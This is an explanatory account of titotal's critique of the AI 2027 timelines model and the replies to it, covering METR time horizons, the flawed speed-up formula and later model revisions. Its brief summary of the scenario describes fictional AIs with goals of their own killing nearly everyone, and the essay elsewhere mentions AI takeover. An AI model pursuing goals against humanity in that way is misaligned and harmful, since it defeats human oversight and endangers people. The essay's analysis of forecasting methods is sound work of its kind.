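# The reception of titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timeline models, and what later models changed

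## The AI 2027 timelines model and titotal's objections

titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) is a long essay about the forecasting model behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which artificial intelligence becomes superhuman in 2027. Its author, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, argued that the model was badly built and that many readers had mistaken it for rigorous research. The group behind AI 2027 offered titotal a bounty, wrote a long reply and later replaced the model with a new one.

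Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project, which produced it. Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs come close to automating all coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence about a year later. In one of its two endings, the race with China continues and AIs with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its AIs turn out to be safe.

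The year in the title was the authors' mode (the single year they thought most likely), not their median (the year by which they gave even odds). These can differ when a forecast has a long tail, since 2027 can be the most likely year even though most of the probability lies after it. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts across the board, was 2028 in April 2025, and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the writing began. In the Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander conceded that the team kept the old date partly because it "would be annoying to change".

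Several research supplements accompanied the story, and titotal critiqued only one, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). This supplement estimated when a leading AI company would first have a "superhuman coder" internally. To meet the definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each agent must complete coding work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic chose this milestone because they expected AI research to accelerate sharply once machines did the coding.

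### METR's time horizons

The forecast relies on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a skilled person about a second. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Specialists made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, and the researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. They then tested AI models on the same tasks.

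For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes humans, and p is the AI's chance of success. The number β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, which the AI 2027 forecasters used, is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%. Both horizons measure how long tasks take humans, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people.

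The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months over the whole period. The 80% horizons grew at nearly the same pace but were four to six times shorter. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that current models almost always succeeded at tasks of under four minutes but failed at more than 90% of tasks of over about four hours.

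Kwa and colleagues acknowledged limitations in their work. AIs did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback. The human times also came from people new to the material. On problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task rated at one hour on METR's scale would therefore take an engineer experienced with the material much less than an hour.

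### Two routes to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's first method, time horizon extension, extrapolates METR's trend to a level that they judged sufficient for a superhuman coder. It starts from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They set the initial doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9, a compromise between METR's seven-month trend and the faster pace since 2024 of about 3.5 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later supported that choice, putting the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months.

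The endpoint was far more of a guess. Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month projects in real work would be enough, then raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale to allow for the gap between test tasks and real work. The 80% range around that figure was one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic, also a co-author of METR's paper, chose a month and a half. Both figures are well beyond what METR can measure, and METR has warned on its task page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

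Lifland gave a 45% chance that the trend was exponential, with every doubling taking equally long, a 45% chance that it was superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that growth would slow down. Jurkovic gave the same options 50%, 40% and 10%. Going from fifteen minutes to ten working years takes a little over 16 doublings. These would take about six years at a constant 4.5 months each, or about three years if each were 10% quicker than the last. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalled thinking that growth "should probably be superexponential", but the data offered little support and many others disagreed, so exponential and superexponential growth got similar weight.

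Counting in doublings also assumes that each doubling adds roughly the same amount of difficulty, or at least that the amount changes in a regular way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The forecast's 15-minute starting point falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, which may account for some of the quick progress around 2025.

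The forecasters then made two smaller corrections, adding about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough and subtracting about one because companies have better models internally than they release. In the simulation, AI assistance also accelerates AI software research by a factor, called the research speed-up, that grows as the AIs improve. The program runs many times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from their ranges, to produce a spread of dates.

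Lifland put more trust in the second method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research problems on which human experts get eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven problems and set the bar at a score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human could average. The best AI score at the time was roughly 0.6, and an S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 during 2026. An AI that did very well on RE-Bench would still be some way from replacing engineers, so the forecasters listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

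| Gap to cross after RE-Bench | Lifland (median, months) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity: codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops: only a vague description, no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects: several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
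| Specialisation: the actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed: 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about three and a half years and FutureSearch's to more than six. The calendar time is shorter because the research speed-up applies here too. Lifland expected algorithms to improve 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder existed.

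With Lifland's parameters, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second a median of December 2028. The 80% ranges ran from late 2025 to 2039 for the first and from late 2025 to beyond 2050 for the second. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, after allowing for the chance that the model was wrong, was 2030.

### What titotal objected to

titotal had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail. What changed the plan was the scenario's spread, including a YouTube video with millions of views. titotal had written about AI forecasting before, in a 2024 post that tested a supposedly superhuman forecasting bot, but claimed no expertise in AI, only in computational modelling. Working in spare time, titotal read the code, some 300 lines of it, and redrew the curves that it implied. The exchange with the authors was friendly. For several weeks titotal wrote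 to them about errors, and Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual mistakes, agreed with parts of it and promised changes to the write-up, while rejecting titotal's general view of how to forecast.

Much of the essay concerns the superexponential curve, which reaches infinity within a few years from any starting horizon. Many other curves also grow faster than an exponential, and titotal found no good reason, in theory or in the data, to give this one about 40% of the probability. The "exponential" case is superexponential too, because it includes the research speed-up. When titotal ran the formula for that speed-up backwards, it implied a much larger gain in research speed since 2022 than the authors themselves believed had occurred. Switching the speed-ups off made Lifland's median under the second method four years later.

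The second method looked to titotal like the first with more guesswork. The simulation doesn't use the curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores; the forecasters chose a date by judgement. They also guessed the time horizon and doubling time at that future date, although METR's data describe the present. The method also relies on estimates of the gaps, which titotal saw no way to validate because they concern a technology that does not yet exist.

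Titotal also objected to a rising curve used to publicize AI 2027 on its website and in its authors' posts. Readers took the curve for the forecast, but Lifland confirmed to titotal that the model had not produced it.

Finally, titotal thought the wide ranges still understated the uncertainty. The first version of the model held the 15-minute starting horizon and the 10% shortening fixed in every run. More fundamentally, someone with a plausible story about which data points to ignore could fit METR's record with curves in which the superhuman coder arrives in less than a year, in ten years, or never.

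Anyone who reads the code can check whether it uses a curve fit or whether a formula gives odd results for 2022. The dispute over the superexponential curve is harder to settle because it depends on how much judgement a forecast may contain when there is little evidence. titotal wanted "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation" before anyone based decisions on a model's output, and offered no alternative forecast.

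### The revision that came first

The model had already changed when the essay appeared on 19 June 2025. Lifland's revision, dated 7 May, went online on 8 June without an announcement. titotal had written most of the critique by then, and added a short section on the new version, judging it better in some respects but finding that most of the objections still applied. In a reply under titotal's post, Lifland apologised for not announcing the revision.

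The revision moved the first method's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the second's from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest cause was a more careful treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which added 13 months to the first method and 8 to the second. Lifland also let the 10% shortening vary from run to run. titotal calls for this change in the essay, but it was already in place eleven days before the essay was published, and it moved each median by only about a month. Lifland thanked Peter Johnson in the update's notes for suggesting or inspiring all of these changes.

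## How forecasters, commentators and the press responded

titotal posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people who worry about AI risk do much of their arguing, and on the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. Readers voted it up heavily on both. Even Lifland agreed that the model contained mistakes, so people mostly argued about how much the mistakes mattered and whether anyone should act on a model like this one.

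### Mowshowitz's analysis

The most detailed response came from the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, he went through the objections one at a time and agreed with many of them. Like titotal, he thought the forecasters should have treated nearly all of the model's inputs as uncertain.

Mowshowitz also accepted that a Reddit user's test, which titotal had passed on, exposed a fault in the model. The user started the model from a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. That adds about 36 doublings, yet the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. Mowshowitz explained that the model's accelerating effects are supposed to begin at roughly the present level of ability, so it doesn't work properly when started from a much lower level. A better version would delay those effects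 until AIs could do tasks lasting minutes. But the forecasters had always started from 15 minutes, so he didn't think the fault affected their dates.

Mowshowitz argued elsewhere too that a forecaster has to justify a choice only if it changes the result. For instance, titotal had objected that the S-shaped curve depends on the highest score AIs can reach on RE-Bench, which nobody knows. Mowshowitz replied that this ceiling hardly matters as long as it is above human performance.

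This defence works less well for the research speed-up. Run backwards, the formula implied that algorithms were improving 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's estimate was between 3% and 30%. Mowshowitz granted the point, but suggested that AI assistance might have made little difference before 2025 and could then grow quickly once agents became good enough to be useful. He may be right, but the formula is a smooth curve with no such threshold, and he conceded that it needed reworking. The flaw matters because the speed-ups shorten the forecast substantially.

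Mowshowitz was more worried than titotal about Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates, and wanted to know how their judgements for the two methods fitted together. Under the first method, they disagreed widely about the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Yet for the time horizon stage of the second method, both chose a median of about half a month. titotal called this weird but did not pursue it.

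He concluded that the objections changed the likely date but not the basic account. He found 2027 plausible for a superhuman coder, though his own median was substantially later. He would have kept something like the first method for his own forecast, with more uncertainty about when superexponential growth begins and how strong it is, and used the list of gaps only to inform his intuition.

Much of the disagreement was about what standard a forecast should meet. Mowshowitz thought titotal was judging the forecast as if it were a physics model, and in places demanded too close a match with past data. He argued that nobody can forecast human affairs with the precision needed to land on the moon, but people still have to make decisions, and they make better ones when forecasters share their probabilities and reasons. His criticism somewhat overstates what titotal had asked for, which was either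 strong conceptual reasons or a good match with existing data.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that more uncertainty makes both early and late dates more likely. A reader replied under his post that superhuman AI could hardly arrive more than a year or two before the scenario's date, but could arrive much later.

He gives titotal too much credit at one point in his analysis, where he writes that Lifland had revised the model in response to a draft of the essay. Lifland credits Peter Johnson in his notes on that revision, and he recalled in the interview with AXRP that Johnson had pointed out problems before titotal did. Johnson never wrote a long post about them, which may be why few people connect him with the changes.

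### The argument over the word "bad"

Mowshowitz liked the essay's content much better than its title. He wrote that even without the word "bad" in the title, readers would have known that titotal disagreed with the model, and he said there were similar jabs throughout the essay. He also listed earlier headlines and taglines from titotal's blog, including one that describes the blog's usual subject as "debunking singularity nerds", but he did not allege bias.

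In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the word "bad" in the essay's title. He argued that titotal had already discussed the details privately with the AI 2027 team, so the essay was mainly for everyone else, and many people read only the title. titotal wanted to tell them that a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige, and Nanda doubted that gentler wording would have done this as well. Mowshowitz agreed that the title suited that goal but wished titotal had chosen a different one.

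On LessWrong, a commenter accused Mowshowitz of a double standard because he hadn't complained when AI 2027 also set out to change what people take seriously, with a gripping story and a publicity campaign. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He had helped make many of the choices about how AI 2027 was presented, and admitted he was biased. He argued that dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, had commented on drafts before the publicity began, and that AI 2027 never did anything as crude as calling an opponent's work bad in a title. The first commenter replied that titotal had also consulted the other side before publishing.

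### Who had reviewed the model

Tyler Cowen, an economist and blogger, called the critique excellent and said it vindicated his long-held view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". Mowshowitz found this absurd, because a qualified stranger had examined the model in public and its authors were correcting it. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote. One of his readers objected that journals have good reason to review work before they publish it, and that most people who will ever read AI 2027 had read it before titotal's objections appeared.

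The AI 2027 team's account supports that reader's view. titotal had noted the team's statement that hundreds of people reviewed the text. When someone on LessWrong asked whether any of these reviewers had raised titotal's objections, the team said that none had. It had sent the timelines write-up to the people who read later drafts of the story, but believed that almost none of them looked at it. The FutureSearch forecasters did look at it, but the team had mainly wanted their estimates of the inputs and hadn't specifically asked about the model's structure. The team estimated that it had spent about 5% as much effort on the timelines model as on the story.

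Habryka argued that the critique did not matter much, because the model was only a rough check on a date the team had reached in other ways. Kokotajlo thought this understated the model's role. The year 2027 had come from his own judgement and a crude early version of the second method, but the team would have rewritten the story if the finished model had made 2027 look implausible. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning, and that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work.

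If that is right, faults in the model weaken the case for 2027 less than they would if the date had come directly from the model. But it would also strengthen titotal's complaint about presentation, because a casual reader who saw the charts and simulations would naturally assume that the date rested on them.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

Lifland replied under titotal's EA Forum post within hours, speaking for Kokotajlo as well. Lifland offered a $500 reward for the mistakes titotal had found, but defended publishing the model, which Lifland considered the "least bad" available. Lifland argued that publishing it showed readers where the team's dates came from, allowed people like titotal to criticise it and gave others something to build on. Lifland also challenged critics to produce a better model.

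Ben West, a co-author of METR's time horizon paper, questioned titotal's objection to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". He asked whether any model met titotal's standard and, if none did, how people were supposed to make such decisions. West would have had no difficulty with the essay if titotal had merely concluded that 2027 was a bit less plausible than AI 2027's authors believed.

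Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, had recently made a simpler forecast from METR's paper, with a median of 2030 and less than a 10% chance for 2027. In a comment on titotal's post, he judged that far fewer of the objections applied to his forecast, though it still allowed too little uncertainty about the type of curve to fit. titotal had drawn six curves to show how much depends on that choice. JWS, a pseudonymous commenter who had read a draft of the essay, thought the six curves showed the central problem, which was that METR's record had only 11 data points, so people's prior beliefs about AI largely decide which curve they find convincing. JWS valued AI 2027 for exposing its authors' assumptions to scrutiny, not for its dates.

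Even if the curve were reliable, it would not show what a given time horizon means in practice. Another commenter, akash, noted that METR's tasks are mostly tidy and easy to score, so an AI could do well on them and still struggle with open-ended work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the forecast is explicitly about an AI that can handle messy research engineering, and that the authors had adjusted for the difference, though perhaps not by enough. In January 2026 David Mathers argued in a comment on titotal's post that whether AIs reach a year-long horizon in three years or seven matters less than whether transformative AI would then be close or still decades off.

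Gregory Lewis thought West had quoted titotal too selectively. In Lewis's reading, titotal concluded that the work behind AI 2027 shouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already believe it. On this reading, someone who wants to base decisions on toy models should use many different ones, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give this one very little weight. Lewis also pointed out that titotal had instead recommended choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that could turn out very badly if the forecast is wrong.

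JWS went further and gave two examples of models that were worse than nothing. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. In the 2010s, advocates of austerity in Europe relied on the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* until other researchers found a spreadsheet error that had limited an average to 15 of about 20 countries. West answered that "model" was meant to include any reason for a belief, including intuition. In West's view, intuition doesn't automatically deserve more trust than AI 2027, although it may prove better on inspection.

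That removed some of the disagreement, since JWS had meant only formal, quantified models. JWS's examples show how much harm a model can do when people trust it too much, which was titotal's worry about AI 2027. They are weaker evidence against a model that readers treat as one rough guess among several. Mowshowitz, who sided with Lifland, also accepted that a model must reach some minimum quality to be useful, even if it is the least bad one available, but he thought AI 2027's model met that standard.

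How good a model needs to be also depends on its use. Arepo, who had checked titotal's essay for errors, accepted AI 2027 as an argument for not dismissing an early date out of hand, but found it much harder to defend as a reason to redirect a large share of charitable or global spending. Arepo also feared that people would use it to justify worsening relations between the United States and China, raising the risk of a war that Arepo thought more likely in the next decade than an AI takeover. A newcomer to the forum took nearly the opposite view, asking whether rigour mattered at all when so much was at stake and any alarm that went viral was welcome.

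Lifland largely agreed with the advice to make robust plans, but found it hard to follow without at least a vague idea of the odds. A plan can't be robust to everything, and titotal hadn't said how likely AGI was by, say, 2030. A LessWrong contributor who works on AI governance and admired the critique gave an example of the difficulty. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics or work with the current administration at once, while someone who expects it in thirty years would do better to spend a long time building expertise, and a compromise could work badly in both cases. The same writer looked for people who had changed their lives because of short timelines and found them moving into AI safety, saving more, or putting off a house or children for a while. Most of these choices would do little lasting damage if AGI came late.

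The authors' longer written reply rests on a similar argument, that the alternative to modelling is intuition and that using both is better than using intuition alone. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which takes a large investment at the start and brings its benefits over a career. Someone who ignores AGI when deciding is in effect assuming that it is far away, while someone who avoids all such commitments is assuming that it may be near. The example makes a good case that nobody can avoid having some view about timing, but it doesn't show that this particular model improves on a rough guess, which is what titotal had disputed.

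### Exact probabilities for uncertain guesses

Lifland had defended adjusting a model's output by intuition. In a comment on titotal's post, Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on decisions under severe uncertainty, asked why anyone should express such intuitions as precise numbers, and suggested that many of the model's problems came from doing so.

The usual approach is to give each possibility a single probability and choose the action with the highest expected value, meaning the average value of its outcomes weighted by how likely they are. DiGiovanni thinks that when the evidence is very ambiguous, any single figure is arbitrary. It is better to keep a set P of probability assignments that fit the evidence, and to prefer action A to action B only if

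EV_p(A) ≥ EV_p(B) for every p in P, and EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) for at least one p in P

where EV_p is the expected value under assignment p. If neither action beats the other in this way, both are permissible.

Suppose that leaving a job to work on AI safety makes sense only if the chance of a superhuman coder by 2027 is above 10%, and that the evidence is compatible with any probability from 2% to 40%. A conventional forecaster must choose one number, which then determines the decision. DiGiovanni's rule gives no reason to prefer either leaving or staying.

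Greenblatt disagreed. He thought that an ideal reasoner would use exact probabilities, and that in practice people also do better by acting on their best estimates, provided they allow for errors in their models and are wary of actions with a large downside. He added that an honest range for a hard question would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which would leave people unable to choose anything. DiGiovanni replied that the ranges for everyday questions can be much narrower, and that the rule doesn't favour inaction, since doing nothing is another option to compare with the rest. He also rejected the idea that a way of forming beliefs should be judged by how well it performs.

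The reply deals with the worry about paralysis but makes the rule less useful to titotal, who objected most to people changing their plans because of AI 2027. If leaving the job and staying are both permissible, the rule gives no grounds for criticising those people.

### Academics, podcasts and journalists

Another academic besides Cowen took an interest in the subject. In July 2025 a reader of titotal's post pointed to a similar one by David Thorstad, a philosopher who often writes critically about effective altruism.

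Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, read both titotal's essay and the authors' reply before interviewing Lifland. Lifland said that titotal had made some good points and that the team had adjusted the model because of them, but still found the essay too dismissive of this kind of work. Lifland accepted some criticisms of the forecast but rejected nearly all the arguments about whether such forecasts are worth making. AI 2027 had received far more attention than the team expected, but Lifland was disappointed by how little good work had built on it, and thought so many people focused on the year partly because of the title.

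Journalists also mixed up the forecasters. When the team put a later model online, its front page showed results based on Lifland's inputs, with a label next to the graphs. According to Lifland, journalists still attributed the dates to Kokotajlo, who is better known, and the team concluded that it was safer to display Kokotajlo's results. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave the latest official medians for AGI as 2035 on Lifland's own inputs and 2030 on Kokotajlo's. Anyone who attributed the 2035 date to Kokotajlo would think that Kokotajlo's forecast had become seven years later since AI 2027, rather than two.

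## Errors the authors accepted, and how far they moved the forecast

Of the faults titotal found in the model, the one that moved the dates most was in the formula for the research speed-up.

### The speed-up formula

The speed-up starts at a value m₀ in 2025 and reaches m₁ when a superhuman coder arrives. In between, the published code set it at

m(x) = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^x

where x is the fraction of the necessary progress made so far. Lifland's central values were 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. The formula also works for negative x, so titotal ran it backwards, using Jurkovic's inputs, and found that the speed-up fell to about 0.6 in 2022. From that figure titotal calculated the 66% gain since 2022 that clashed with Jurkovic's 3–30%. (The rounded figures, 1.1 and 0.6, would make the gap larger still.) A speed-up below 1 also makes no sense if it measures AI assistance against having none,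 since it would mean that the tools of 2022 had slowed researchers down.

titotal suspected that the forecasters had expected the starting value of 1.1 to take care of the past by itself. To get 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 out of this formula, titotal calculated, they would have to lower the final value to 1.17, which leaves hardly any acceleration to forecast.

The authors found a different remedy. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland explained that the code left out a step. It should have applied the formula only to the part of the speed-up above 1, then added the 1 back:

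m(x) = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^x

Halfway to a superhuman coder, the published code gave √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06, while the intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87. The two agree at the start and the end and differ everywhere else:

| Progress towards a superhuman coder (x) | Published formula | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (before the start) | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
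| 0.25 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 0.75 | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

In the model, half of AI progress comes from software and half from computing power, which the speed-up doesn't affect. Overall AI progress halfway through was therefore about twice the 2024 pace, when it should have been about 1.4 times. Correcting only the formula moves the first method's median nine months later.

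Lifland admitted that the write-up wasn't precise enough to prove which formula was intended. The best evidence for the intended formula is that the original code stored each speed-up with the 1 already subtracted, which would be odd unless the plan was to use it that way. That formula also relies on an intuition, that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% is about as hard as going from 20% to 40%, and so on.

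To test the corrected formula, the AI Futures Project first collected six people's estimates of how much past AI models had accelerated research, then ran the formula backwards. The results were reasonably close to the estimates. But the six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three trainee researchers working with the project, and nobody has measurements to check their estimates against. The test answers titotal's complaint that the model contradicted its authors' own beliefs, though it can't show whether a superhuman coder would speed up research 8.5 times.

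The correction also changed how well the model reproduces METR's past time horizons. The faulty formula had slowed past research so much that the exponential curve passed fairly near the early data, while the superexponential one missed badly. After the fix, the superexponential curve fits much better and the exponential one misses the three earliest points. The authors attributed much of this good fit to luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. They wrote that they would have caught the error if they had.

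### The benchmark curve that the simulation ignored

titotal's complaint about RE-Bench was easier to settle. The fitted curve reached the target between early 2026 and early 2027, but the forecasters had given the simulation ranges of their own: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

titotal at first called this a falsehood and said that the write-up left the chosen dates out entirely. That was a mistake. The dates were in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal had been looking at a later summary. When the authors pointed this out, titotal corrected the essay and apologised, but still thought that the write-up implied that the curve fed into the simulation.

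The AI Futures Project rejected that reading. The forecasters had given different dates, which they couldn't have done if both had simply used the curve, and the write-up cited the lack of a new record score in early 2025 as a reason for departing from it. Still, the authors agreed that the text was unclear and added a sentence saying that the curve had informed the dates but not fully determined them. Casual readers probably missed the table too, since someone reading closely enough to redraw the model's graphs had missed it.

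titotal had also asked why the method needed a benchmark stage at all, when METR's data allowed it to start from the present. The authors basically agreed that it didn't. Lifland had explained in June that the stage was partly left over from a version of the model older than METR's time horizon paper, and the reply adds that the team was short of time.

Two smaller objections concerned the stage after RE-Bench. At that stage, the code shortened the doubling time to about three months even in the exponential runs, where it was supposed to stay constant. The authors accepted that this wasn't ideal, but thought it made little difference. titotal also noticed that Lifland's estimate for handling large codebases assumed a three-month doubling time, although in a superexponential run the doubling time would have fallen to little more than one month by then. The authors replied that this "might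 be true."

The authors objected to titotal's graph comparing the second method with METR's data. The second method measures a task's length by the time top experts need, while METR's testers were slower, so a fair comparison would raise the model's curves about fivefold. The superexponential curve would then be closer to recent data but further from the data before 2023, and the exponential curve would still fit poorly. The write-up hadn't explained the difference, and the authors apologised for the confusion. They removed the RE-Bench stage from their next model.

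### The public graph

The curve used to publicise AI 2027 did not come from the model, and it had other faults. Its caption said that each doubling of the time horizon was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The first version placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out METR's two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. How people used the curve worried titotal most. Alexander and Kokotajlo had added results for new AI models to versions of the graph and presented the match as support for AI 2027, though Kokotajlo said it was far too early to be sure.

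In June Lifland compared the curve with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that the curve didn't represent them well. Months later the authors also found a coding error in it. The program made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. Doubling a logarithm squares the number, so one such step takes a horizon of 8 seconds to 64 seconds, not 16. The curve therefore rose faster in 2025 than nearly all the March 2027 runs, but ended up in about the same place at the start of 2027. The intended curve also rises faster than the typical run, but is well within the normal range.

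The AI Futures Project apologised for the error, then argued that the graph had "understated our case". The published curve was higher in 2025 than the typical simulation run, so a new AI model that landed on the curve was ahead of the simulation. If the graph had shown the simulation instead, the model would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates.

That is right about the direction of the evidence, but it doesn't meet titotal's objection, because readers were still judging the forecast by a curve that didn't come from it. The authors also granted that the new results were minor evidence, mostly about how fast time horizons were doubling rather than whether growth was superexponential. Yet Kokotajlo had described the new data in his post as consistent with AI 2027's "controversial superexponential prediction".

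Lifland had planned to replace the curve with a real model run before the launch but ran out of time. The authors thought titotal made too much of this, because most people who saw the graph on social media had never heard of the timelines model and would take the graph as a picture of progress in the story, as the team intended. The website now shows the old curve alongside runs from the model, with a note about the change.

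### From a comment to a full reply

In the first reply to titotal, on 19 June 2025, Lifland accepted three mistakes: the graph, the awkward fit between the RE-Bench dates and the time horizons, and an argument for superexponential growth that actually counted against it. Titotal received $500 for them, more than the $100 that the AI Futures Project had advertised for an error when it launched AI 2027.

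The speed-up formula was not among the errors the team accepted. Lifland wrote that they hadn't had time to study that part of the essay and probably wouldn't, because it mostly concerned the April version of the model. But titotal had pointed out that the May revision still contained the same equation. Lifland also wrote that the size of the speed-up seemed reasonable. He and Kokotajlo doubted at first that the critique would significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would.

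The full reply came in December 2025, with an apology for the delay. Its authors still disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that the mistakes made the model "bad", but they now listed the formula first among the points they thanked titotal for. They had also paid Peter Johnson $500.

Johnson's main contribution to the May revision concerned an assumption the team hadn't noticed it was making. In the April model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast. In practice, improvements get harder to find. Lifland and Jurkovic's revised model assumes that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress, so a constant pace requires more and more effort. A second change, which moved the forecast by five months in the first method, made superexponential growth more likely to begin as time horizons lengthen.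 In the April model, each run was set at the start to be superexponential or not. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of AI progress comes from software added another three months.

The fixes prompted by titotal and Johnson, along with a few the authors thought of themselves, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project doesn't break down this 27-month delay by fix, but the May revision had already added 18 months, and the corrected formula adds 9. On that arithmetic, Johnson's suggestions account for roughly two thirds of the delay.

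The authors called a shift of this size substantial but normal for the field. Kokotajlo recalled a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI that put the computing cost of running transformative AI at no less than a hundred million times GPT-4's, which Kokotajlo thought was far off. In another well-known model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, correcting a few inputs moves the median from about 2040 to about 2030. These examples show that the AI 2027 team wasn't unusually careless. They also support titotal's view that nobody should rely heavily on such models, since a few wrong numbers can shift the result by years. The 30% figure also depends on the rest of the model, including the superexponential curve that titotal rejected.

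### The model of December 2025

On 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner released a replacement through the AI Futures Project. *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses three stages to forecast both when AI will automate coding and what happens afterwards.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. This is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, because the AI doesn't have to be 30 times faster than the best engineer. The model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) such an AI would need. It then simulates how soon a company could reach that level as its computing power, workforce and help from AI change.

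In the second stage, AIs catch up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. AI research then no longer needs people. In the third stage, AIs improve themselves, possibly as far as superintelligence. The pace depends largely on whether their taste improves fast enough to offset new ideas becoming harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs it doesn't, and if taste alone were improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the runs, the doublings get faster.

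Several features address criticisms that the authors credit to titotal. The simulation starts in 2012, so anyone can see what it implies about the past, and a website lets readers change the inputs and see how the curves change. A single optional gap replaces the long list of gaps after RE-Bench.

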